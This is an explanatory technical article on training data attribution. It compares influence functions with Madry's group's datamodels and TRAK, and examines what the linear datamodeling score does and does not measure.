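# Datamodels and TRAK as rivals to influence functions

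## What are influence functions, and what did datamodels offer instead?

Training data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a chosen output of a machine-learning model. If the output is an image classifier's confidence that a certain photograph shows a dog, the scores rank the training photographs by how much each one raised or lowered that confidence. Engineers use these scores to find mislabelled data, explain errors and catch test images that have leaked into a training set. Statisticians developed the oldest method, the influence function, in the 1970s. Aleksander Madry's group at MIT has since proposed two alternatives. Datamodels (2022) learn the effect of the data from a very large number of retrained networks, while TRAK (2023) approximates it from a few.

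All of these rest on a counterfactual question: what would the model have output if its training data had been different? The direct way to find out is to delete an example, train again and compare the outputs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so scoring each one this way would take 50,000 training runs. One run per image is far too few, because training is random. Two networks trained on identical data differ because of their starting weights and the order of the examples, and this variation easily hides the effect of one image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that estimating each example's effect on a test image's accuracy to within a standard deviation of 0.1 would take millions of runs on a dataset of this size.

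### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the statisticians' shortcut to modern machine learning. Suppose a model has parameters θ that minimise R(θ), its average loss over n training examples, and write L(z,θ) for its loss on a single example z. Instead of deleting z outright, give it a little extra weight ε, so that the training objective becomes

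$$R(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta).$$

At the new minimum the gradient of this objective must again be zero. Expanding that condition to first order around the old minimum shows that the parameters move by −εH⁻¹∇L(z,θ), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n. For any output f of the model, the predicted change is then

$$f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

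The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, which gives the direction the parameters would move if z were removed, before accounting for the other examples. An example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient near zero and so hardly any influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other examples by shrinking the movement in directions where the training loss curves steeply and enlarging it where the loss is nearly flat. The first factor, the gradient of the output, measures how much the output depends on the parameters that moved. Influence is large when removing z moves the parameters in a direction that the remaining data constrain only weakly and that strongly affects the output.

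Deep networks make the middle factor difficult. A network with a million parameters, small by present standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided ever writing the matrix down. They needed only its inverse multiplied by one vector, the gradient of the output, and iterative solvers can approximate that product from many cheap multiplications by H itself. One such solve per test example is enough, since a simple dot product with each training gradient then gives all the scores. (EK-FAC, a later factored approximation, makes the inversion affordable for much larger networks.)

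The other difficulty is that the inverse may not exist. The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, but the loss of a deep network is flat in many directions and curves downwards in some if training stopped early. The inverse divides by the curvature in each direction, so it is undefined where the curvature is zero, and a tiny curvature makes the estimate far too large. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the inverse multiplies movement along a direction of curvature 0.0001 by about 99 instead of 10,000, while a direction of curvature 10 hardly changes. Damping removes negative curvature only if λ is larger than the magnitude of that curvature. Many researchers therefore also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton approximation, which is built from first derivatives of the model's outputs and has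 no negative curvature for the usual losses. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this damped Gauss-Newton matrix for language models.

### Estimates against retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting a single training example and training again. For logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images.

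The agreement did not hold in larger networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) measured it with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. For the MNIST test digit with the highest loss, the correlation fell from 0.87 in the small network to 0.22 in ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. In a tiny network, small enough to compute the exact Hessian, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. The results were less uniform than the paper's title suggests, since the 13-layer VGG13 still reached 0.63 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, correlations stayed below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

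Some of that last failure comes from how it was measured. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more epochs (full passes through the data) without deleting anything, the loss on one of the two test images dropped by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one image. They suggested measuring the influence of groups of examples at this scale.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to five causes. Two are approximation errors, because the formula is linear where the true response is curved and the iterative solver is inexact. The other three arise because the formula and retraining compute different things. Retraining normally starts from random weights, whereas the formula describes a small step away from the trained ones.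 Damping acts as a penalty on distance from those trained weights. And if the original training stopped early, much of the change during further training comes from the extra steps, not from deleting the example. In the neural networks they tested, these three differences contributed more to the mismatch than the approximation errors did.

Bae and colleagues then wrote down a target that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With θˢ for the trained weights and yᵢ(θ) for the network's prediction on training example i, it is the solution of

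$$\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta^{s})\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^{s}\rVert^{2}.$$

The middle term pushes the loss on z up, as if the network had to unlearn it. The first, in which D is a measure of mismatch derived from the loss, keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were, and the last keeps the weights close to θˢ. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and the change in test loss depended heavily on the target:

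| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These figures come from about 20 deletions per network, so individual entries are rough, but the difference between the columns is too large to be sampling error. Later work still uses this interpretation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) defends its damped Gauss-Newton matrix on the grounds that it gives the exact influence on the PBRF, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance.

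Whether this makes influence functions useful depends on the task. As Bae and colleagues argue, the PBRF may work well for finding mislabelled examples in a trained network. It is not suited to predicting how a network would behave if it were trained from random weights on different data, which is what datamodels try to predict.

### Building a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated the whole of training as a black box. They collected many cases of what went in and what came out, and fitted a simple function to them. A datamodel belongs to one target input, say a particular test photograph. It takes a list of which training examples were present and returns a predicted output on that photograph, with no reference to pixels, gradients or network weights. The procedure runs as follows:

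1. Choose a subset fraction α, most often one half, and draw a random subset containing that share of the training set.
2. Train a new network from scratch on the subset.
3. Run it on the target input x and record the margin, which here means the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.
4. Repeat m times, then fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of examples present.

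If the vector 1_S has a one for every training example in the subset S and a zero for every other, the regression solves

$$\hat{w}=\arg\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(w^{\top}\mathbf{1}_{S_i}-\text{margin}(x;S_i)\big)^{2}+\beta\,\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The fitted vector has one weight per training example, and those weights are the attribution scores. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, one adds up their weights. The penalty β‖w‖₁, known as L1 regularisation, drives most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on a small part of the training set. Without the penalty, a regression on 300,000 networks predicted the results of training on new subsets less accurately than a regression with a well-tuned penalty on 10,000.

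Datamodels predict the margin rather than whether the network classifies an image correctly. For more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either every network was right or every network was wrong, which leaves a regression no variation to fit. Margins vary continuously, and across repeated runs on one subset they are roughly normally distributed, which suits least squares.

A datamodel describes a learning algorithm, including its architecture, optimiser and training schedule, rather than one trained network. Two training runs on the same subset will give different margins on x. The regression averages over these differences, so its weights capture what the algorithm tends to produce. An influence function is computed from the weights of one trained network, so its scores can change with the random seed alone. Knowing what the algorithm tends to produce is more useful to a developer choosing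 data for the next training run than to one investigating a strange answer from a deployed model, since that answer may be a quirk of one run.

The subset fraction α determines the size of the patterns a datamodel can detect. Suppose a photograph of a plane against blue sky has hundreds of similar images in the training set. If every subset contains 90% of the data, many of those images are always present, so the margin barely changes and the regression gives each image little weight, even though the group matters. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, and the regression can then spread the effect over its members. An unusual photograph that depends on two or three training images needs larger subsets, because small ones almost always lack those images. In a simulation with groups of known size, Ilyas and colleagues confirmed that a small α was better for predicting the effect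 of large groups and a large α for small groups.

Feldman and Zhang had already used random subsets to reduce the computation that leave-one-out retraining requires. They trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. To score a training example's influence on a test image, they took the accuracy on that image among networks trained with the example and subtracted the accuracy among those trained without it. Every network thus contributes to the score of every example. Ilyas and colleagues proved that with half-size subsets and infinitely many networks, these empirical influences equal, up to a constant factor, the weights of an unpenalised linear regression on correctness. Empirical influences are therefore a kind of datamodel, though a noisy one. With 100,000 CIFAR-10 networks, their Spearman correlation with model outputs on new subsets was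 0.05. Most of the improvement came from recording margins instead of correctness, which raised the correlation to 0.21. L1-regularised regression raised it further to 0.32.

### How well datamodels predict

For their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks at α = 0.5 and fitted a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images. They then drew new random subsets of the same size, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins. Predicted and averaged margins had a Pearson correlation above 0.99. This correlation pools all the test images, which raises it because some images are easier than others whatever the training subset. The averaging also removes the randomness of single runs. Both help explain why the correlation is higher than the 0.32 given above, which is an average of image-by-image correlations, apparently against single runs, and is based on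 a third as many networks. Madry's group later adopted the linear datamodeling score as its standard measure, which uses an image-by-image rank correlation.

Removing chosen images from the full training set is a harder test, because the regression was fitted only on random halves. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images for 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 satellite photographs labelled by land use. They picked some groups by the highest or lowest datamodel weights and others by rival methods, then retrained 20 times without each group (10 times for the CIFAR-10 groups picked by rival methods). Predicted and actual changes in margin had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite images, where they used α = 0.75. Pooling groups of such different sizes makes a high correlation easier to get, but the correlation was even higher among groups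 chosen the same way. It weakened somewhat but stayed high when they removed as many as 10,240 images, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

Datamodels also gave a measure of how fragile individual predictions are. For each of the 300 CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make the average margin negative, which they counted as misclassification. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough. The paper's introduction gives a figure below 200, probably because it leaves out a safety margin. Removing the number of images first estimated flipped only 67% of the predictions on retraining, so the researchers enlarged every group by a fifth, after which 92% flipped. Adding a fifth to 200 gives roughly 250. Changing labels was more effective than removing images,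 since mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction for half of the test images.

In the same search, removing 40 images chosen by datamodel was enough to flip a fifth of the predictions, while the best rival method required removing more than 600. This is limited evidence against influence functions, because the one tested covered only the last layer of the network. Feldman and Zhang had found that when they retrained only the last layer, their influence estimates were much worse and missed memorised examples altogether. An influence function for the whole network might have done better.

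### The price

The CIFAR-10 networks took little compute to train. Each was a nine-layer ResNet that trained in 17 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, using code tuned for speed. A machine with eight A100s could train about 40,000 networks a day, so the 300,000 for α = 0.5 would take it about a week. Smaller subsets needed more networks, with 1.5 million at α = 0.1. The total across both datasets and all values of α was about four million.

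Hardly any network of practical interest trains in seconds. If one took a full day on the same machine, training it 300,000 times would take more than 800 years. A few hundred runs would not be enough, because the regression has to estimate a separate weight for every training example, and Ilyas and colleagues found that prediction error levelled off only once the networks far outnumbered the examples. Larger models usually come with larger training sets, so both the number of runs and the time per run increase. Madry's group designed TRAK to avoid most of this computation by using the gradients of a few trained networks.

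## What does the linear datamodeling score measure, and how far can it be trusted?

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method's scores for training examples predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training set. Madry's group proposed it in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). To show that TRAK was accurate for the compute it used, they needed a test that could compare it with influence functions, datamodels and any other method that scores each training example.

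Park and colleagues objected to the existing tests. Many papers displayed the training images with the highest scores and let readers judge whether they looked relevant. That is subjective, and a training image can resemble a test image without having much effect on the model's prediction for it. Comparing scores with the effects measured by leave-one-out retraining is objective, but it takes too much computation for a large network. Other researchers checked whether the scores helped with a practical task, such as finding mislabelled examples, but Park and colleagues thought these results depended too much on the details of the task to allow comparisons between settings.

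### From scores to a correlation

Suppose a method has given every training example a score for its effect on one test example x. The LDS for x then takes four steps:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train several models on each subset and average their outputs on x.
3. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
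4. Rank the subsets by average output and again by prediction, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

With τᵢ for the score of training example i, f̄(x;S) for the average output after training on S, and ρ for the Spearman correlation, this is

$$\text{LDS}(\tau,x)=\rho\Big(\big\{\bar f(x;S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

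A method's overall LDS is the average over many test examples. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each containing half the training data, trained five models on each, and averaged over 2,000 test examples. They used the same 500 models for every test example and every method. For classifiers, the output is the margin log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

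A training set of four examples is enough to see the calculation. Let their scores be 3, 1, −1 and 0.

| Subset | Predicted output | Rank | Margin after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| {2,4} | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| {3,4} | −1 + 0 = −1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The method ranks the best and worst subsets correctly but swaps the middle two. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

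Doubling every score gives predictions of 8, 4, 2 and −2, which leaves the ranks and the LDS unchanged. Adding 10 to every score makes no difference either, because each subset contains two examples and every prediction rises by 20. The LDS therefore measures the order of the predictions, not their size. It also doesn't show whether an example helps or harms the output, only whether it helps more than others do. A method can score well and still be very wrong about how much the margin will fall when someone deletes part of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that the best earlier methods make large errors of this kind. When they plotted two of those methods against real retraining, they first rescaled the predictions to match the spread of the true results.

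Park and colleagues describe datamodels as an "oracle" for the LDS. A method scores highest when its attributions, summed over random training subsets, best predict the outputs of models trained on those subsets, and datamodels are fitted to exactly those outputs. Hardly any additive method could beat datamodels fitted to enough networks, but with too few the regression is noisy and another method may well do better. The LDS therefore measures success at the task datamodels were built for, whereas Bae and colleagues had shown that influence functions approximate something else.

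Developers of Hessian-based methods have nevertheless adopted the score. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) call it a standard metric and use it to evaluate both TRAK and EK-FAC. Roger Grosse led the work that applied EK-FAC influence functions to large language models and co-wrote the paper that introduced the PBRF. His use of the LDS makes it hard to dismiss the score as one group's test for its own methods, but it doesn't prove that the test is good.

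### Noise from retraining

Averaging five models per subset does not remove the randomness of training. Vary and colleagues compare two variances. One is the scatter of single training runs on the same subset around their long-run average. The other is the variation of that long-run average from one subset to the next, which is the only part any attribution method could predict. They write λ for the ratio of the first to the second (it has nothing to do with the damping constant λ in influence functions). Averaging R runs per subset divides the scatter by R, so a method whose true Pearson correlation is r will show a correlation of only

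$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, described this effect in 1904. Its size depends heavily on the dataset. For the median test example, Vary and colleagues estimated λ at 3.43 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and 0.19 on QNLI, where a language model decides whether a sentence answers a question. On CIFAR-10, in other words, a change of random seed moves the margin far more than a change of training subset does. The difference probably arises because the CIFAR-10 networks start from random weights, while the language models start from the same pretrained weights every time. Putting r = 1 into the formula gives the highest correlation that a perfect method could show:

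| Dataset | λ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Under the original five-run protocol, noise thus shrinks the correlation by about 23% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on QNLI. A method with a true correlation of 0.5 on both would score about 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on QNLI, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it works better on language than on images. Raw scores are therefore not comparable between datasets, or between papers that used different numbers of runs. Comparing methods on the same retrained models is much safer, because for any one test example the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor.

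The datamodels' rank correlation of 0.32 on CIFAR-10 is also better than it looks. It apparently came from single runs, and if their noise was similar, the formula implies that even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.46.

More runs per subset would reduce the distortion, but for a fixed number of retrainings they leave fewer subsets to rank. Vary and colleagues instead train at least two models on each subset, use their disagreement to estimate the noise variance, and subtract its share from the variance of the averaged outputs. In the bounds they prove, cutting the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many retrainings with plain averaging, and about 100 times as many with the correction. They also used two runs per subset to estimate the score that five runs would have given, which matched the accuracy of ordinary five-run averaging with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings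 across the three datasets. The conversion from Pearson to Spearman correlation assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. That is only roughly true, but the resulting discrepancy stayed below 0.006 in 220 settings.

A separate bias comes from ranking a limited number of subsets. With M subsets, the Spearman correlation is off on average by 3(κ − ρ)/(M + 1), where ρ is the true value and κ is Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of subsets the two rankings put in the same order. Kendall's correlation is usually closer to zero, so the bias lowers the score. For normally distributed data and a true value of 0.30, ten subsets would give about 0.27 on average, and 100 subsets about 0.297. The bias is therefore slight under the original protocol, but it matters when using fewer subsets, because averaging over thousands of test examples does not remove it. Vary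 and colleagues corrected for it by combining the two correlations. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets then gave as accurate an estimate as 96 had without the correction.

Attribution scores contain noise too, and averaging them over an ensemble of separately trained networks raises the LDS. If one method uses ten networks and its rival uses one, the difference in their LDS partly reflects ensemble size. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of a large ensemble to within 0.008 from two members, although TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five because its scores were noisier.

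### Why adding up scores works

Step 3 of the LDS assumes that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their separate effects. This need not hold for neural networks, but nearly all the methods being tested assume it too. Datamodels are additive by construction, and influence functions are first-order approximations, which are also additive.

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022), Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues looked for a general reason why adding up the effects of individual training examples might work. They treated the output on a test example as a function of which training examples are present, and split that function into a constant, a part for each single example, a part for each pair, and so on. The best linear predictor captures the constant and the single-example parts exactly, so its error comes entirely from the parts for pairs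 and larger groups. They showed that this error must be small if the output is stable, meaning that two random training sets with limited overlap give similar outputs. One would expect a well-trained network to be stable, since it would learn much the same things from two large random samples of the same data.

They estimated the error for 1,000 test examples, and it was below 10% of the total for almost half of them. This supports the LDS less than it seems to, because the total includes the constant term. Suppose a margin averages 5 and varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 1. Even if a linear predictor explained none of that variation, the error would be only 1/26 of the total, or about 4%. The correlation, which ignores the constant, would be zero. This may also explain why the linear fit looked worse for examples near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close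 to zero. The group-removal experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, described earlier, are better evidence for additivity because they compared predicted changes with actual ones.

Saunshi and colleagues also found a simple case in which adding up the effects of removing single images greatly underestimates the effect of removing them all. Suppose the model classifies a photograph correctly only if more than half of a set of 100 related images is in the training data, and each image is present with probability 0.75. About 75 are usually present, so removing one almost never matters, and the 100 separate effects on the probability of a correct answer add up to less than 0.00001. But removing all 100 lowers that probability from nearly 1 to 0.

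Measuring the margin instead of the probability largely avoids this problem. If the probability rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as more related images are included, then log(p/(1−p)) rises in a straight line, and the separate effects add up exactly. Park and colleagues cite this result as one reason for their choice of margin. They also removed a layer that squashed their QNLI model's outputs into a fixed range, and report that this raised the LDS. They acknowledge that an output that is far from additive limits the score of every method. A low LDS may therefore come from poor attribution, noisy retraining or an output that can't be predicted by adding up separate effects, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

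*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the score fails. The training data has four blocks, and a model succeeds only if it has seen at least one of blocks 1 and 2 and at least one of blocks 3 and 4. By symmetry, each block deserves the same credit, so the predicted output is the same for every pair of blocks, although four of the six possible pairs succeed and two fail. Because the predictions are all tied, their correlation with the actual outputs is undefined, even though the attribution scores divide the credit correctly.

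Their experiments show the same loss in trained models. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers to chain together arithmetic relations. Some blocks of training data taught the same relation, while others taught relations that were useful only in combination. With eight blocks, one nonlinear datamodel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retrained outcomes. The correlation fell to 0.386 when they reduced the same datamodel to one score per block and added up the scores, as the LDS requires. With 24 blocks, a linear datamodel's squared error was 66.9% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 7.1% for their best nonlinear datamodel.

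These tasks are small, and the researchers designed them to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on combinations of ten blocks of facts about sports and music, the nonlinear datamodel explained 67% of the variation and the linear one explained 58%. Interactions can also matter more with ten large blocks than with 50,000 single images, because a random selection of blocks can easily omit every source of some fact. The additivity assumption favours neither TRAK nor influence functions, because both produce one fixed score per example, but it means that a method can't raise its LDS by predicting joint effects.

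### What random halves leave out

The subset fraction limits what the LDS can test, just as it limits what a datamodel can detect. If a test photograph depends on 100 similar training images, nearly every random half of the training set contains between 40 and 60 of them, so the LDS cannot test whether a method predicts the effect of removing all 100. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which studies image generators, rejects the LDS partly for this reason. In CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, many attributes appear in more than half of the images, so plenty of examples remain after random removal. The effect of removal on the generator can then be sharply nonlinear, appearing only after enough examples are gone.

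The LDS also doesn't test deliberate removals. An engineer who has found the 20 training examples most responsible for an error will want to know how the model would behave if trained without them, but the chance that a random half of the training set omits all 20 is about one in a million. Ilyas and colleagues covered this case by searching for the smallest group of images whose removal flips a prediction. Researchers now call this a brittleness test, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports one alongside the LDS.

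Scores for single examples are even harder to judge. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 differ in about 25,000 images on average, counting those present in one and missing from the other. The score for any one image therefore contributes almost nothing to the ranking, and a method could get it completely wrong without noticeably changing its LDS. The LDS can show that a method's scores are informative as a whole, but a claim that a particular document caused a particular answer needs separate evidence.

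Other removal rates are possible. Park and colleagues computed TRAK scores from models trained on half the data and tested them on models trained on 75%, using only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Test examples with high scores in one setting tended to have high scores in the other, with some loss of accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom remove a random 1% of the training data instead of half. They also fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that retraining has no random noise. They call the result an LDS, but it measures how well a method predicts changes in one specific model, whereas the original averages over training runs. A high score under their protocol is no sign that a method would do equally well on random halves.

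### Models too large to retrain

The original protocol requires 500 training runs on half the data, about as much computation as 250 full runs, which is manageable when a run takes minutes. To study the score itself, Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, 8,000 times on subsets of WikiText-2. Nobody can repeat the pretraining of a current large language model hundreds of times. Even a text-to-image model of minimal quality takes about eight GPU-days to train on a standard set of captioned photographs, according to *Concept-TRAK*, so the 64 runs it gives as a typical minimum would take more than 500 GPU-days. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) adds that the computation required also rules out using the LDS to choose a method's own settings, such as the amount of damping. Engineers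 therefore have to run these methods on the largest models with settings they could not check against retraining.

One substitute is the tail-patch score, which measures how much more probable a text becomes after one further training step on the examples that an attribution method ranks highest for it. *LoRIF* (2026) compared this score with the LDS where both were feasible to compute and found a strong linear relationship across attribution methods, except for one based on the similarity of internal representations. It recommends the tail-patch score for models on which the LDS would take too much compute. The agreement is encouraging, but no one can confirm that it holds for those larger models. The effect of one small step is also, to a first approximation, a dot product between the gradient for the text and the gradients for the chosen examples, so a method that ranks examples by gradient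 similarity could score well without being able to predict the effects of retraining.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for attribution, offers a retrieval test for models that users cannot retrain many times. The test uses a synthetic collection of facts and checks whether a method finds the training documents that logically imply a given statement. Because the right answers are known in advance, it avoids the subjectivity of inspecting examples by eye. But a document can imply a statement without being the reason the model learned it, so a method can do well on the test by finding relevant documents rather than influential ones. Park and colleagues saw this as the main weakness of visual inspection too.

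## How does TRAK work, and what did its authors show?

TRAK replaces a trained network with a logistic regression and scores the training examples for that simpler model. Since 1981, statisticians have had a good formula for calculating how deleting one example changes a logistic regression's predictions, without retraining it. Most of the method serves to approximate the network closely enough for that formula to apply. TRAK stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, which describes the first two of the method's five steps.

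### From a network to a logistic regression

The first step is to linearise. Close to the trained parameters θ*, a network's output on an example z is roughly

$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\theta^{*})+\nabla f(z;\theta^{*})^{\top}(\theta-\theta^{*}).$$

This is a linear model in θ whose input is the gradient ∇f(z;θ*) rather than the pixels or words of z. Two examples count as similar if their gradients point the same way, so that a parameter change that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. Researchers call the table of dot products between these gradients a neural tangent kernel, or the "after kernel" when it is computed at the end of training.

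To make the linear model a logistic regression, Park and colleagues chose the output with care. They use the same margin as in the LDS, f = log(p/(1−p)) for a correct-class probability p. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1+e⁻ᶠ), so the standard classification loss becomes

$$-\log p=\log\big(1+e^{-f}\big),$$

which is the loss of a two-class logistic regression whose labels all happen to be "correct". The number of classes has dropped out. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and an approach that compared them in pairs would need up to a million regressions, where TRAK needs one. For language models the researchers add up the same margin over the words to be predicted.

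The second step shrinks the gradients, which have one entry per parameter. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P to get a much shorter vector φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z;θ*), with k entries. In most of the experiments k was between 4,000 and 20,000. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that random compression of this kind roughly preserves dot products, up to a common factor. Park and colleagues argue that this is enough, because when a linearised model trains in very small steps, its outputs depend on the gradients only through their dot products. For 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, P would fill more than a terabyte, so their code generates the random entries as needed instead of storing them.

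### From a logistic regression to scores

The third step applies the 1981 formula. Delete training example i, start from the old optimum, and take one step of Newton's method towards the new one. The output on z then falls by about

$$\frac{\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-h_i}.$$

Here φᵢ is the compressed gradient of training example i, and Φ is the matrix that has all n of these as its rows. The model gives example i's correct class the probability pᵢ, and R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1−pᵢ). The leverage hᵢ measures how strongly the example pulls the fit towards itself. Park and colleagues dropped both hᵢ and R, which leaves

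$$\tau(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q,$$

where Q is a diagonal matrix with entries 1−pᵢ. The result is a row of n numbers, one score per training example. A positive score means that training on the example raises the margin on z. Q gives little weight to examples the model already classifies with confidence. The matrix to invert has only k rows and columns.

The inverse (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ divides credit among training examples with similar gradients. Suppose k = 2 and there are ten training examples, nine with compressed gradient (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). A test example with compressed gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with each, so gradient similarity alone rates all ten equally. But ΦᵀΦ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so applying its inverse gives each of the nine a score of 1/9 and the other a score of 1 (leaving Q aside). The lower scores make sense because deleting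 one of nine near-copies changes little.

Fourth, TRAK averages over several models to reduce the effect of the random seed. Each model trains on a different random subset of the data, typically half. As with datamodels, training on random halves reveals the effect of near-duplicates, which is hidden when all the copies are present. Averaging over halves also brings TRAK closer to what datamodels estimate. TRAK averages Q across the models separately from the rest of the formula, then multiplies the two averages. This gave a higher LDS than averaging finished scores (0.499 against 0.416 on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10).

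The last step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any that would cross zero to zero. Like the L1 penalty in datamodels, it is based on the assumption that a prediction depends on few training examples. It helped only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Park and colleagues left it out for the two-class tasks.

### TRAK is itself an influence function

The single-model formula can also be reached from the influence function. With the loss log(1+e⁻ᶠ), the gradient of the loss on training example i is −(1−pᵢ) times the gradient of its margin. The Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian is, up to a factor of 1/n, the sum of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) times each margin gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Put both into the influence formula, compress the gradients, and reverse the sign so that helpful examples score positive. The result is

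$$\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

which is TRAK's score before R is dropped. Park and colleagues point out this second derivation themselves.

TRAK and "Hessian-based influence functions" differ less than their names suggest. Both multiply a test gradient, an inverse curvature matrix and a training gradient. EK-FAC keeps the full gradients and simplifies the curvature matrix by factoring it, while TRAK compresses the gradients and then inverts a small matrix, ΦᵀΦ, exactly. TRAK also uses no explicit damping, because ΦᵀΦ is normally invertible when there are fewer compressed dimensions than training examples. The remaining difference is that TRAK averages over an ensemble of models, which can also be done with influence functions.

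TRAK departs from the Gauss-Newton formula only by dropping R, which was an empirical choice. The paper's main text says that R has little effect, but in the appendix, restoring it lowers the LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.499 to 0.403.

### Accuracy for the computation

The paper's appendix lists the LDS of each method with the number of models and the minutes on one A100 processor. These are results from 2023:

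| Dataset | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20 models, 20 min) | 0.199 (5,000 models, 2,500 min) | 0.037 (1 model, 20,000 min) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10 models, 640 min) | 0.344 (20,000 models, 176,000 min) | 0.114 (1 model, 18,000 min) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100 models, 2,920 min) | 0.145 (30,000 models, 525,000 min) | 0.037 (20 models, over 100,000 min) |

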